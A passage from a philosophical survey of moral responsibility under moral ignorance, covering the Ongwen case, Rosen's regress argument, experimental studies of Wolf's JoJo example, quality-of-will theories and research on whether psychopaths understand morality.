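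His childhood did affect the sentence. The judges thought the crimes grave enough for life imprisonment but gave him 25 years, accepting the prosecution's suggestion that his history warranted a reduction of roughly a third. They added that the LRA had abducted many children, some younger than he was, and that few had made such a "steep and purposeful rise". This shows that children in his position could turn out differently, but not how hard that would have been for him.

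Kenny (2024) points out in *Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen* that the judges never said whether they reduced the sentence because Ongwen had suffered or because his suffering had partly caused his crimes. A judge can be lenient towards a man because he has suffered, or because he is dying, without thinking him any less to blame. The judges also wanted Ongwen to have a realistic chance of building a new life, so we can't treat the one-third reduction as a measure of how much less blame he deserved. On appeal, Judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, who dissented in part, gave a reason that does bear on blame. She argued that the trial judges had paid too little attention to how Ongwen's upbringing affected the development of his brain and his moral values.

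His lawyers argued that he would never have committed the crimes if the LRA had not abducted him. The victims' lawyers replied that he would not have committed them if he had escaped, or had behaved differently once he had power. Both claims can be true. Some outside experts went further, and the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Dominic Ongwen* (2022) quotes their view that some former child soldiers are not responsible because other people's treatment of them caused their crimes. But every adult's conduct has causes in childhood, so this can't be enough without an account of what the treatment left them unable to do. (Whether it matters that the LRA shaped him on purpose is a question about manipulation, which a later section takes up.)

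Reuters (2021) spoke to two other people whom the LRA had abducted. Grace Acan, who lost a child in captivity, said that Ongwen could have left once he was an adult, as others did, and that he deserved prison. Louis Lakor didn't deny that Ongwen had done wrong, but thought he should be forgiven "because like me also, I killed but I was forgiven."

### The regress argument

So far it has seemed that people who do wrong out of ignorance are to blame if they could have known better. Michael Zimmerman, in "Moral Responsibility and Ignorance" (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003), argued that this is much harder to show than it looks. Their arguments differ in detail, but share this outline:

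1. Someone who doesn't know that he is doing wrong is to blame for it only if he is to blame for not knowing.
2. He is to blame for not knowing only if his ignorance results from something he did or failed to do earlier, for which he is to blame.
3. If he didn't know that the earlier act or omission was wrong either, the first two premises apply to it in turn.
4. This can't go back for ever, so if he is to blame at all, he must at some point have done wrong knowingly.
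5. Such knowing wrongs are rare, or at least we can rarely tell that one has occurred.
6. So people who do wrong are rarely to blame, or we can rarely tell that they are.

Zimmerman concluded that people are to blame much less often than we think. Rosen concluded that we can hardly ever be confident that someone is to blame.

One of Rosen's examples is an American father in the early 1950s who saves for his sons' college education but not his daughters'. He and his friends think this is perfectly fair. Perhaps he should have thought harder about it, but that never occurred to him, and there may have been no moment when he realised that he ought to question his views about women and decided not to. If there was no such moment, the argument implies that he isn't to blame. It implies the same about most of Wolf's slaveowners, even if they were neither insane nor unusually limited.

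Rosen also counts a wrong as knowing only if the agent acts against his own judgement of what he has most reason to do, like a man who accepts a third glass of wine that he thinks he should refuse. A burglar who knows that burglary is wrong but thinks his own profit matters more doesn't meet this condition. According to Rosen, he too is ignorant, since he doesn't know how much moral reasons matter, and the argument then applies to that ignorance as well. Few victims would accept this as an excuse, and a defender of premise 1 could refuse to apply it to this kind of ignorance. The burglar's wrong would then count as a knowing one, and premise 5 would be much less plausible.

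### Does moral ignorance excuse at all?

Premise 1 is appealing because of cases like that of the nurse with the mislabelled vial. In "Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?" (2011), Elizabeth Harman argued that relying on such cases is a mistake, because ignorance of facts and ignorance of right and wrong affect blame differently. The nurse can care about her patient as much as anyone should and still inject the wrong drug. But suppose a planter knows that a woman will be heartbroken if he sells her child, and sells the child anyway because he believes he is entitled to. He knows the facts that make the sale wrong, but he doesn't care about them enough. On Harman's view, he is to blame for both the sale and the belief, even if he never neglected any duty to examine his opinions.

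Rosen can ask how it is fair to expect the planter to refrain from something he sees no good reason to avoid. Harman's argument shows that the sale reflects badly on the planter, but it doesn't really answer this question. It may therefore establish that the sale is attributable to him without establishing that he is accountable for it. Her view also has the awkward consequence that, if eating meat is seriously wrong, a conscientious man is to blame for eating it even if he has read the arguments and honestly concluded that it is permissible.

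### Blame for beliefs nobody chose

According to premise 2, people are to blame for ignorance only if it results from something else they are to blame for. The reason is that we can't choose our beliefs directly, so the fault must lie in how we managed them. In *Involuntary Sins*, Adams (1985) rejects the underlying idea that we are ethically accountable only for what we voluntarily do or fail to do. Anger, for example, isn't voluntary in this sense. A man may be trying hard not to be angry with his sister for her success, and she could still reproach him for his anger.

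Adams applies the same idea to beliefs. A young man who comes out of the Hitler Youth with its opinions about Jews can be reproached for them, however he acquired them, because they are part of who he now is morally. This seems right about reproach, but it is less clear that it justifies harsher responses. We might tell the young man that his opinions are vile and still think it unfair to punish him as severely as someone who learned better at home and joined in anyway.

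### Could he have known better?

William FitzPatrick, in "Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance" (2008), accepts that blame for acting in ignorance requires blame for the ignorance, but he denies that blame for the ignorance must trace back to something the person knew was wrong. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who thinks his way of doing business is acceptable. Potter is clever, hears plenty of criticism, and lives among people who show him a different way to behave. He stays ignorant because he is arrogant, dismissive and self-indulgent. FitzPatrick holds that someone is to blame for his ignorance if he could reasonably have been expected to avoid or correct it, given his abilities and opportunities, and failed to because he exercised vices like these. Potter can therefore be to blame even if he never refused to listen while believing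 that he should.

Neil Levy replied that it isn't reasonable to expect people to do what they see no reason to do. If Potter sincerely thinks his critics are sentimental fools, it would be irrational by his own standards to spend time on their complaints. This is a fair point about some people, but probably not about Potter. He presumably checks his accounts and knows that clever men make mistakes when it suits them, so by his own standards he has a reason to wonder whether he is making one here. FitzPatrick's reply to the regress applies best to people who are careful about everything except the beliefs that benefit them.

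FitzPatrick's argument works less well where the whole society is wrong. In the novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim, a slave, to escape and believes that this is wicked. He tries to blame his upbringing, but in the passage that Faraci and Shoemaker quote, his conscience answers, "There was the Sunday-school, you could a gone to it". This sounds like FitzPatrick's argument, but the Sunday school would have taught him that people who help slaves escape go to hell. Similarly, an ancient slaveholder who consulted the wisest people he knew might have become more confident that slavery was acceptable. What we can reasonably expect of someone depends on whether he had access to good advice.

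### Choosing not to know

Michele Moody-Adams, in "Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance" (1994), doubts that the people in Wolf's examples were as ignorant as they seemed. *Affected ignorance* is an old term for choosing not to know what one can and should know. For example, a factory owner might tell his managers to meet their targets without telling him how. Moody-Adams thinks a lot of supposed cultural blindness is affected ignorance. She objects to saying that a culture makes people unable to see that a practice is wrong, because a culture continues only as long as people keep it going, and those who benefit from a practice have a motive not to examine it closely.

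The history of slavery gives her view some support. The ancient Greeks regarded being captured and enslaved as one of the worst things that could happen to a person, so they must have known that slaves suffered. Aristotle, who defended slavery, reported that some people thought it unjust. Several American states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, which makes little sense if slaves were as simple and contented as their owners claimed.

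Affected ignorance can answer the regress argument on its own terms. If a slaveowner suspected that he ought to listen to the abolitionists and refused to, he knowingly did wrong at that point, and premise 5 seems to greatly overstate how innocent people are. But defenders of the argument will say that many slaveowners hid this suspicion from themselves so well that they never noticed doing so. It is hard to know how many did, because the letters and diaries of someone who successfully avoided a thought look much like those of someone who never had it. We have most reason to suspect affected ignorance where people made an effort to keep the question from coming up. In 1836, for example, the United States House of Representatives adopted a rule that it would set aside petitions about slavery without discussing them, and it kept some version of the rule until 1844.

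## How people judge JoJo: the experiments

Arguments about slaveowners, Mr Potter and JoJo all depend on readers sharing the philosopher's verdict about a particular person. Wolf expects her readers to doubt that JoJo is responsible for having people tortured. If they don't, her argument against the deep self view loses its third step. Several philosophers and psychologists have since given ordinary people stories like hers and asked how much the wrongdoer is to blame.

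### Three versions of JoJo

Faraci and Shoemaker began to doubt Wolf's verdict while teaching. Their students needed a lot of coaching to agree with it, mainly because they found it hard to believe that JoJo couldn't see that torture is wrong. They agreed only when the example made JoJo's country an island with no links to the outside world, and they went back to assigning blame when the example was someone like Uday Hussein, Saddam's son.

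In their 2010 experiment, Faraci and Shoemaker gave each student at Bowling Green State University who took part one of three stories, with 30 students per story. In every version, JoJo is a dictator who has people tortured on a whim and wholeheartedly approves of being that sort of person. The students rated how blameworthy he was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Faraci and Shoemaker avoided the word "responsible" in the question because people use it in too many senses. They also left out Wolf's remark about JoJo's "crazy sort of power" because it might have suggested that he was insane.

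When the story mentioned no upbringing, the average rating was 5.8, and half the students gave a 7. When JoJo had grown up at his father's side in a country cut off from the outside world, the average was 4.77. It was 4.93 in the third story, where he had the same childhood but spent a year abroad at 21 and learned there that other leaders respect their subjects. The three groups differed significantly overall (F = 4.32, p = .016), and so did the first two (p = .023). The difference between the first and third was not quite significant at the usual .05 level (p = .072), and the second and third did not differ significantly (p = 1).

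Nobody thought the isolated JoJo was entirely blameless, and his most common rating was 6. Because most of the students seemed to agree with the deep self view that JoJo is to blame, Faraci and Shoemaker concluded that Wolf's objection to the view had lost its motivation.

Faraci and Shoemaker themselves set out a reply that Wolf could make. JoJo's childhood did reduce blame, and the year abroad did almost nothing to restore it, as we would expect if the students thought he was unable to learn. The result surprised Faraci and Shoemaker, who had predicted that the year abroad would matter. They suggested that people may not expect mere exposure to remove such deep ignorance, or may think that JoJo had already had plenty of chances to learn.

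They also suspected that their sample was too small, and they were probably right. Based on their published figures, the margin of error on the difference between the second and third stories is about three-quarters of a point either way. The year abroad could therefore have raised blame by as much as 0.9 points, which would cancel most of the effect of the upbringing. The experiment provides good evidence that these students blamed JoJo, but very little evidence of why they blamed him less than the first dictator.

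### Tom and Huckleberry Finn

In 2014 Faraci and Shoemaker compared JoJo with Huckleberry Finn, who does the right thing although his upbringing taught him it was wrong. They replaced both with Tom, a 25-year-old white racist who believes he has a moral duty to humiliate people who aren't white. In some versions Tom grew up in New Orleans, learned to respect everyone equally, and became a racist as an adult. In others he grew up on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous, where people taught him to be racist. Tom then sees a black man who has fallen in the street, and either spits on him or, against his own moral beliefs, helps him up. About 84 people read each version.

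The island upbringing reduced blame for spitting by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01), a large effect. It also increased praise for helping (d = 0.65), whereas praise should have fallen if ignorance simply made people less responsible. Faraci and Shoemaker attributed both results to how hard it was for Tom to see what he should do. They compared him to someone who has learned since childhood that the duck-rabbit drawing shows only a duck. We wouldn't think badly of that person for missing the rabbit, but we would be impressed if they spotted it.

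In *Good Selves, True Selves* (2019), Faraci and Shoemaker reported a rerun of the study with 307 people online. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

| What Tom learned as a child | What he does | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Spits on the man | Blame 6.68 | Blame 6.6 |
| Racism | Spits on the man | Blame 5.4 | Blame 5.5 |
| Equality | Helps the man up | Praise 4.28 | Praise 4.3 |
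| Racism | Helps the man up | Praise 5.40 | Praise 4.9 |

The reduction in blame appeared again, but the increase in praise was only about half as large as before, and Faraci and Shoemaker no longer rely on it. The philosopher Philip Robbins and other researchers at the University of Missouri have also studied why people give less blame and more praise to someone who suffered in childhood (*Why childhood adversity impacts how a person's behavior is judged*, 2023). But childhood suffering isn't the same as bad moral teaching. Robert Harris suffered a great deal as a child, while JoJo was a favourite son who was taught bad values.

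Participants in the rerun also judged whether Tom's action expressed "his true self – the person he really is deep down inside". In 2014 Faraci and Shoemaker had seen no reason to think Tom's upbringing would affect this, since he embraces his racism in every version. But participants thought that spitting expressed his true self less if he had learned racism as a child. They did not think the same about helping the man up. Their answers about his true self statistically explained part of the pattern in blame and praise.

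### The good true self

In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) propose as an explanation that people tend to assume everyone is good deep down, and so assign to a person's true self whichever of his attitudes they approve of. Their paper discusses an earlier study about a man who believes in racial discrimination but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on it. Participants tended to say that he valued equality. When the man instead believed in equality and felt a pull towards discrimination, they tended to deny that he valued discrimination.

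In 2025, Lee and Feldman tested this tendency again in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeating two earlier experiments with 803 Americans and registering their plans in advance. Participants again thought that a change for the better reflected someone's true self more than a change for the worse did, but the effect was about half as large as in the original (partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation an effect explains, fell from .39 to .20). Liberals and conservatives also disagreed about which changes revealed the true self, each group favouring changes that fitted its own politics. This effect was much larger than in the original (.35, up from .04).

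Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that people always assume others are good. Participants gave the Tom who learned about equality as a child nearly the maximum blame for spitting, but only moderate praise for helping. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people give a wrongdoer the benefit of the doubt when something outside him, such as his upbringing, readily explains what he did. They add that a bystander loses nothing by doing this. Had participants been asked how angry they would be if Tom spat on them, his childhood might have made no difference. The sister of the man JoJo had tortured to death might not make any allowance for JoJo's childhood either.

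They still conclude that the theory linking responsibility to the true self remains "on solid ground". This seems too optimistic, because the true self participants have in mind isn't the deep self of Frankfurt or Watson. A liberal and a conservative can read the same description of what a man endorses and disagree about who he really is. For Frankfurt, JoJo's wholehearted endorsement of his cruelty is enough to make it his own, but many ordinary people would apparently still wonder whether he is cruel deep down. Their idea of a true self seems to include a moral standard, which is what Wolf thought the deep self view was missing.

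### Measuring ability as well

Daigle and Demaree-Cotton asked 413 people online whether the wrongdoer could have known better, a question missing from the experiments above. In their story, too, Tom has either a good or a bad moral upbringing and spits on a black man, but both versions state that "Deep down, Tom truly is a racist" and that the real Tom is a very bad person. In the table, higher numbers mean more blame, a closer link to his true self, or more ability to have known better. By convention, an effect size (r) of .1 is small and .3 is medium.

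| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Good upbringing | Bad upbringing | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How blameworthy Tom is | 6.68 | 6.05 | .30 |
| Spitting expressed his true self | 6.36 | 5.64 | .28 |
| He was able to recognise that it was wrong | 5.13 | 4.19 | .22 |
| He was able to motivate himself to do right | 3.90 | 3.72 | .03 (not significant) |

Daigle and Demaree-Cotton then estimated how much each of the other ratings contributed to the 0.63-point drop in blame. Lower true-self ratings accounted for about 0.25 points and lower ratings of his ability to recognise the wrong for about 0.09, which leaves nearly half of the drop unexplained. The difference between the two contributions was only just statistically significant.

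These estimates call for caution because participants rated blame first and answered the other questions on the next page. Someone who had already given Tom a low blame rating might have said that the act wasn't really him to justify that rating. Newman and colleagues addressed this problem in their last experiment by directly changing people's beliefs about the true self, and concluded that those beliefs do affect praise and blame.

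The last row of the table is odd, because it is hard to see why a healthy man with a good upbringing would be unable to motivate himself not to spit on someone. Some participants may have taken "lacked the ability" to mean that he didn't motivate himself, confusing lacking a capacity with failing to use it.

A second study, with 302 people, replaced the upbringings with mental disorders. In its scenarios, a man kicks and spits on someone because of a football rivalry, because he is a callous psychopath, or because he has a paranoid delusion.

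| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Football rivalry | Psychopathy | Delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How blameworthy he is | 6.75 | 6.06 | 4.33 |
| The act expressed his true self | 5.87 | 5.61 | 3.60 |
| He was able to recognise that it was wrong | 5.02 | 3.86 | 2.59 |
| He was able to motivate himself to do right | 4.06 | 3.21 | 2.73 |

Participants blamed the deluded man much less than the football fan (r = .73) or the psychopath (r = .50). They also gave him much lower true-self ratings (r = .61 and .54) and much lower ratings for the ability to recognise the wrong (r = .49 and .29). He received 2.42 points less blame than the fan, of which true-self ratings accounted for about 0.71 points and the rated ability to recognise the wrong for about 0.24. The rated ability to motivate himself again made no detectable difference.

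In a third study, Daigle and Demaree-Cotton asked people to explain their judgements. Of the usable answers, 42 per cent mentioned what the wrongdoer could know, understand or care about, and only 9 per cent mentioned anything like his true self. Another 35 per cent rejected mitigating circumstances altogether, with answers like "A crime is a crime".

Daigle and Demaree-Cotton conclude that neither Wolf's side nor the deep self theorists can use these verdicts against the other, because the considerations that each side emphasizes both influence the verdicts. They point out that blaming Tom less is easier to justify if the reason is that his childhood left him less able to see what was wrong, rather than that it made his racism less truly his. But a theory based on ability makes it hard to justify the nearly full blame that people give the psychopath.

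### Manipulation

JoJo's father shaped him deliberately, and this might affect people's judgements too. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested which features of manipulation reduce a person's responsibility, in seven experiments with 480 people each. In one of their stories, a businessman in Manhattan deliberately knocks over a café table to kill Cedric, who is sitting opposite. In one version, a tourist has dropped a drug into the businessman's coffee to make him want to kill. In another, a pigeon has dropped a nut into it, and he would rather kill someone than be scalded. Across all the stories, the person in the businessman's position scored 3.52 out of 7 for responsibility after the manipulation and 5.74 without it. (The score combined ratings of moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation.)

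The other experiments changed one feature at a time. It made no significant difference whether a human or an animal set off the events, whether the human acted deliberately, or whether he foresaw the reaction. If the tourist intended the businessman's reaction, the businessman's score fell by about 0.4 points. If the tourist also intended Cedric's death, it fell by a further 0.6, but only when the businessman intended the death too. The largest drop came from what Murray and Lombrozo call *bypassing*, which means causing someone's action without going through his normal reasoning and formation of desires. The tourist wanted Cedric dead in both versions of this experiment. The businessman's score was 5.42 when the tourist arranged the spill so that the businessman would choose to kill, and 3.63 when the tourist used the drug.

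The smaller effects may have little to do with manipulation. People also held the tourist less responsible when the businessman intended the death, although the businessman could not have influenced the tourist. People may divide responsibility among everyone who wants the same result. Bypassing was different, because it reduced the businessman's responsibility far more than anything about the businessman reduced the tourist's.

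JoJo got his values from his father's example, not from a drug. If people see this as ordinary learning, we would expect them to blame him a good deal, as the students did. But a small boy's admiration for his father isn't deliberation either. These stories are also about adults whose desires change in a moment, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a whole childhood.

### What intuitions can prove

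Wolf can no longer assume that people agree JoJo is blameless. In the four comparisons of wrongdoers with different upbringings, the worse upbringing lowered average blame by 0.6 to 1.3 points, but average blame never fell below the middle of the scale. These results fit her milder verdict on real slaveowners better than her verdict on JoJo.

The experiments are a much weaker test of Wolf's sanity condition. Participants would have to believe that JoJo is unable to see that torture is wrong, and none of the stories describes him that way. Daigle and Demaree-Cotton's participants rated Tom's ability to recognise the wrong close to the middle of the scale, even after his bad upbringing. Anyone who blames Tom because he could have known better accepts Wolf's condition and thinks he meets it. A better experiment would describe a JoJo who has listened to his critics for years and sincerely tried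 to understand them, but failed, and would check that participants believed this before asking about blame.

Faraci and Shoemaker also admit that "blameworthy" could refer to any of the three kinds of responsibility that Shoemaker distinguishes. A student who gave JoJo a 6 may have meant only that JoJo is vicious. Wolf can accept that he is vicious, because that judgement concerns attributability and her argument is about accountability. Faraci and Shoemaker recommend asking separately about the agent's character, judgement and regard for others.

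Even a perfect survey would show only what people think. Most white Virginians in 1855 would probably have said that a planter was not to blame for keeping slaves, and they would have been wrong. How much weight survey answers deserve depends partly on one's theory of responsibility. For P. F. Strawson, being responsible can't be separated from the practice of holding people responsible, so a theory has to explain settled patterns of blame. Rosen thinks that most confident blame is unjustified, so he can treat the same patterns as facts about psychology.

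If people excuse a man partly because they share his politics, their verdict is poor evidence about what he was able to do. Wolf therefore needs an argument, independent of how most people feel about JoJo, that it is unfair to blame someone who can't see that he is doing wrong. Some philosophers deny that it is unfair.

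## Blame without moral understanding: quality of will and the psychopath

If we resent people only for ill will or indifference, it is hard to see why it matters whether JoJo could have learned that torture is wrong. Philosophers who reason this way defend *quality-of-will* theories, according to which people are to blame for actions that express ill will or too little regard for others. These theories are the main alternative to Wolf's because many of their defenders think that someone who can't grasp morality can still show ill will.

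### What an action expresses

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon argues that an action is blameworthy if it shows something about the agent's attitudes that damages the relations other people can have with him. To blame him is to change one's attitudes toward him accordingly. If you find out that a friend has been mocking you at parties, you may stop trusting him and stop looking forward to seeing him. You have reason to do this whether or not he was ever able to see what was wrong with mocking you.

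In Angela Smith's version, which she calls the rational relations view, people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgements about what matters, including things they never chose. If a neighbour doesn't notice that his music is keeping you awake, this may show that he doesn't take your sleep seriously, so it makes sense to ask him to justify himself. By the same standard, a man who robs a shop because he wants a beer is answerable for the robbery even if he has no moral sense, because he judged his thirst to be a good enough reason and we can ask him to justify that judgement.

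### Huckleberry Finn

In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly argues that someone deserves praise for doing right if he does it because he cares about the things that make it right, and blame for doing wrong if he does it out of ill will or because he doesn't care enough about those things. He doesn't have to think of them as moral.

Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn. In the passage Faraci and Shoemaker quote, Huck has written a note telling Jim's owner where Jim is, and feels washed clean of sin for the first time in his life. Then he remembers his trip down the river with Jim. Jim used to stand Huck's watch as well as his own so Huck could sleep, and once called Huck the best friend he ever had. Huck says, "All right, then, I'll GO to hell", and tears up the note.

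Arpaly thinks that Huck's time with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a person like himself, although Huck would never put it that way. On her reading, he helps Jim for this reason, and not merely because he is too soft-hearted to do what he thinks is his duty. If so, he acts for the right reasons while believing that he is doing wrong, and he deserves credit for it.

This is a good argument against the view that people deserve moral credit only if they believe they are doing right. It has less force against Wolf, who requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Huck plainly has that ability, despite what he learned about slavery as a boy.

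The example also doesn't settle the question of blame. If Huck deserves credit for caring about Jim, despite his beliefs, then JoJo seems to deserve blame for not caring about prisoners, despite his. But Huck's concern for Jim proves that he is capable of concern, while JoJo's indifference doesn't show whether he could ever have cared.

### Talbert's argument

Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, argues that this difference doesn't matter. His main example is Mr Potter, the banker. FitzPatrick thought Potter was to blame because he could have known better, but Talbert is willing to grant that he couldn't. In the film, Potter keeps $8,000 that George Bailey's uncle has mislaid, hoping that this will close George's savings and loan business and have George prosecuted for fraud. Talbert's argument runs roughly as follows:

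1. Potter knows that keeping the money will ruin George, and he willingly keeps it for his own benefit.
2. In doing so, he judges, at least implicitly, that George's welfare is no reason to give the money back.
3. This judgement expresses contempt for George, whether or not Potter is able to see that it is mistaken.
4. Resentment is a fitting response to an unjustified injury that expresses contempt.
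5. So George can fittingly resent Potter, even if Potter could not have known better.

Premise 2 would not be true of the nurse with the mislabelled vial, who didn't know her patient was in danger. Talbert's critics reject Premise 3.

Levy's objection to FitzPatrick also applies here. If Potter could have done right only through a glitch in his thinking, it seems unfair to blame him for not having one. Talbert replies that people whose actions come from glitches or compulsions have an excuse because those actions don't express their judgements, whereas Potter's action fully expresses his. George can accept that Potter saw no reason to spare him and still insist that there was one. The philosopher Bernard Williams compared blame to advice that comes too late, and there is no point in advising someone to do what he can't. But Talbert thinks blame can also be a protest, and a protest can be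 reasonable even if the person blamed will never understand it.

This convincingly defends George's right to complain, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about fairness. A protest does Potter very little harm. If blame also involves shunning him or locking him up, he can ask whether he ever had a chance to avoid it, and telling him how offensive his attitude was doesn't answer that question.

Levy also tries to refute premise 3 with an example. Suppose that plants can be harmed and that this is a reason not to tread on them. We tread on them all the time, but it would be absurd to blame us for it. Talbert answers that we don't know we are hurting them, so our ignorance is ordinary factual ignorance. He thinks we would be to blame if we knew that a plant was in severe pain and trod on it because we thought plant pain didn't matter.

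That seems right, but perhaps only because we already understand why pain matters. Suppose instead that bending a blade of grass is a serious wrong, for a reason no human could understand. We know that we bend grass when we cross a lawn, and we don't treat that as a reason to walk around it. It would be odd to conclude that we hold grass in contempt. Talbert could accept the conclusion and say that a being who understood the reason would be right to resent us. But most people would probably think that this being had misunderstood us.

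### Does contempt require understanding?

Watson raised a similar doubt with an imaginary creature called Psychlops, which *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert, 2021) discusses at length. Psychlops can judge that something tastes good and that this is a reason to eat it, but it can make no other practical judgements. If it eats you, its behaviour implies that your death doesn't matter. Watson thought that Psychlops was "too simple a creature to be malicious, as distinct from ferocious". Treating someone's death as unimportant is therefore not enough for contempt.

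Watson thought differently about psychopaths. They live among us as colleagues and relatives, they can oppose what other people want just because other people want it, and some of them enjoy causing pain. He concluded that they really are cruel. But he also thought that to resent someone is to address a demand to them, and that because psychopaths can't understand moral demands, it makes no sense to hold them accountable.

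Dana Nelkin goes further and denies that psychopaths are cruel. She distinguishes failing to respect someone from disrespecting him. She thinks cruelty and contempt require judging that the victim's moral standing isn't a good enough reason to stop. A psychopath can't make that judgement because he has no concept of moral standing, though he can judge that his victim's pain is no reason to stop. To support this, she imagines a friendly psychopath who likes watching other people enjoy themselves. He gives them pleasure, but never for their sake, so we wouldn't call him kind. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't call an ordinary psychopath cruel.

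Talbert makes the friendly psychopath more appealing by having him enjoy opera, good wine and sharing both with strangers. He may not be kind in the full sense, but something like gratitude would still be appropriate. We still feel grateful to a stranger who says "It was my pleasure", even when we believe him. Likewise, something very like resentment may be a fitting response to a psychopath who harms people, even if "cruel" is too strong a word for him.

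Talbert's better reply is that Nelkin's distinction would also excuse people who could have known better. Suppose two people injure you because it helps them get what they want, and neither considers whether it is wrong. One could have seen that it was, and the other is a psychopath who couldn't. Nelkin says that real indifference means being aware of a moral fact and not caring about it, but the first person wasn't aware of it either. If contempt requires understanding what one is rejecting, then merely being able to understand it isn't enough, and only people who knowingly do wrong are to blame. That would lead back to Rosen's conclusion that very few wrongdoers are to blame.

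This seems to refute the idea that moral competence changes what an action expresses. But Nelkin can still defend the competence requirement using the theory she developed with Brink, on which the ability to recognise wrongdoing matters because it gives people a fair opportunity to avoid blame. The first of Talbert's two wrongdoers had that opportunity and the psychopath did not, even if their actions expressed the same attitude. The dispute is then about whether people can be blamed simply for what their actions express, or only if they also had a fair opportunity to avoid blame.

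### What psychopaths know

The psychopath in these arguments is a rational person who is by nature unable to see anyone else's pain as a reason not to hurt them. Real psychopaths are people who score highly on a checklist, usually psychologist Robert Hare's. An assessor gives up to two points for each of twenty items, such as superficial charm, lying, impulsiveness and lack of remorse, and the usual threshold is 30 out of 40. Sinnott-Armstrong notes in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that psychopaths make up less than one per cent of the population but commit a large share of violent crime.

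For a long time, the main evidence that psychopaths can't grasp morality came from the *moral/conventional task*. A researcher describes misdeeds, such as talking in class and pulling another child's hair, and asks whether each would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, reports that children as young as three say talking would be fine with the teacher's permission but pulling hair would not. They treat the rule against talking as a convention that an authority can change, and the rule against hair-pulling as a moral one.

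In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to a small group of psychopaths in secure psychiatric hospitals and found that they did not draw this distinction. Blair suggested that they did not feel for victims and so could not see what made hurting people different from breaking any other rule. Several philosophers, including Levy, concluded that psychopaths should be excused.

But if the psychopaths thought that all rules were mere conventions, they should have said that anything was acceptable with permission, and they said that nothing was. Blair's explanation was that they wanted to seem reformed so that the hospital would release them. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they believed.

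Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove this incentive. They gave 109 prisoners a list of misdeeds and told them that exactly half were wrong regardless of the rules, so that nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the list, although some components of the score did.

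Levy thinks the new version made the task too easy. It helped prisoners by telling them how many items belonged in each group, and it now asked them what most people would say. An intelligent psychopath could answer that correctly without agreeing with most people, and intelligence did explain about half of the variation in performance. Levy also points out that the task is a poor test of moral understanding in general, because pinching someone is usually less serious than parking across a motorway ramp at rush hour, and boxers can give each other permission to punch.

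Larger reviews have not supported the original finding. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined the results of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. As Larsen reports, they found that psychopaths differed from other people only subtly, and that the differences were "by no means robust". Research looking for a cause in the brain has had similar results. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in their review *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, found mostly no relationship between the two.

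There is little evidence that psychopaths generally don't know which acts are wrong. This weakens the case for excusing them on that ground, but it doesn't show that they understand morality as other people do.

### Knowing a rule and appreciating it

An anthropologist may know every rule of the community she is studying without thinking that any of them apply to her. Levy suggests that psychopaths know moral rules in the same way. They know what other people call wrong but don't believe it is wrong, so they lack moral knowledge.

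Many psychopaths lie, so their answers are not much help in testing this. Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators therefore looked for reactions that are difficult to fake. They presented prisoners with words such as "murder" and measured whether each word triggered an automatic negative response in under a second. Prisoners with low psychopathy scores had this response. It was much weaker or absent in those with high scores, though they reacted normally to unpleasant words unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, in the sense of "appreciate" used in the insanity defence. He thinks courts should find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity and confine them in secure units that specialise in managing them.

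The result is striking, but the test measures an automatic reaction, which isn't the same as appreciation. A detective who has worked on murders for thirty years may no longer react to the word "murder", yet she understands better than most people why murder is wrong. The thought of helping a runaway slave fills Huck with dread, so he would probably react to it as other people react to "murder". We would then conclude from the test that he appreciates a wrong that doesn't exist, and we would miss what he does appreciate about Jim.

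Other studies have tried to separate what people with psychopathic traits judge from what they would do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues (2013) gave 102 students dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Students with more of these traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice the person, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This looks more like a lack of concern than a lack of moral knowledge. However, *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes an online study in which psychopathic traits seemed to affect both people's own standards and their sense of what society accepts. Neither study was of prisoners, and students who score slightly above average for callousness may have little in common with Hare's psychopaths.

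Levy uses Arpaly's theory to argue that even a psychopath who knows the rules deserves less blame than other wrongdoers. On her account, the moral significance of an action depends on the reasons the agent responds to or ignores. Suppose a psychopath in Huck's town doesn't bother to help catch Jim, a runaway slave. He breaks the same rule as Huck, but nobody would admire him for it, because he wasn't responding to Jim's humanity. Levy argues that when this man later breaks a real moral rule, from his point of view he is still only ignoring something that other people make a fuss about.

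The comparison with Huck is a good one, but the cases differ in a way that matters to Talbert. When the psychopath stabs someone, he knows that he is causing terrible pain and treats it as unimportant, whereas we could infer nothing about Huck's attitude to Jim from his staying at home. Levy has a further reply. Many psychopaths have trouble imagining their own past and future. One prisoner told his interviewers that he planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect. Levy infers that such people don't properly understand what it is to have a life with plans, so they can't intend the special harm of destroying one. On his view, their violence is morally more like cruelty to an animal.

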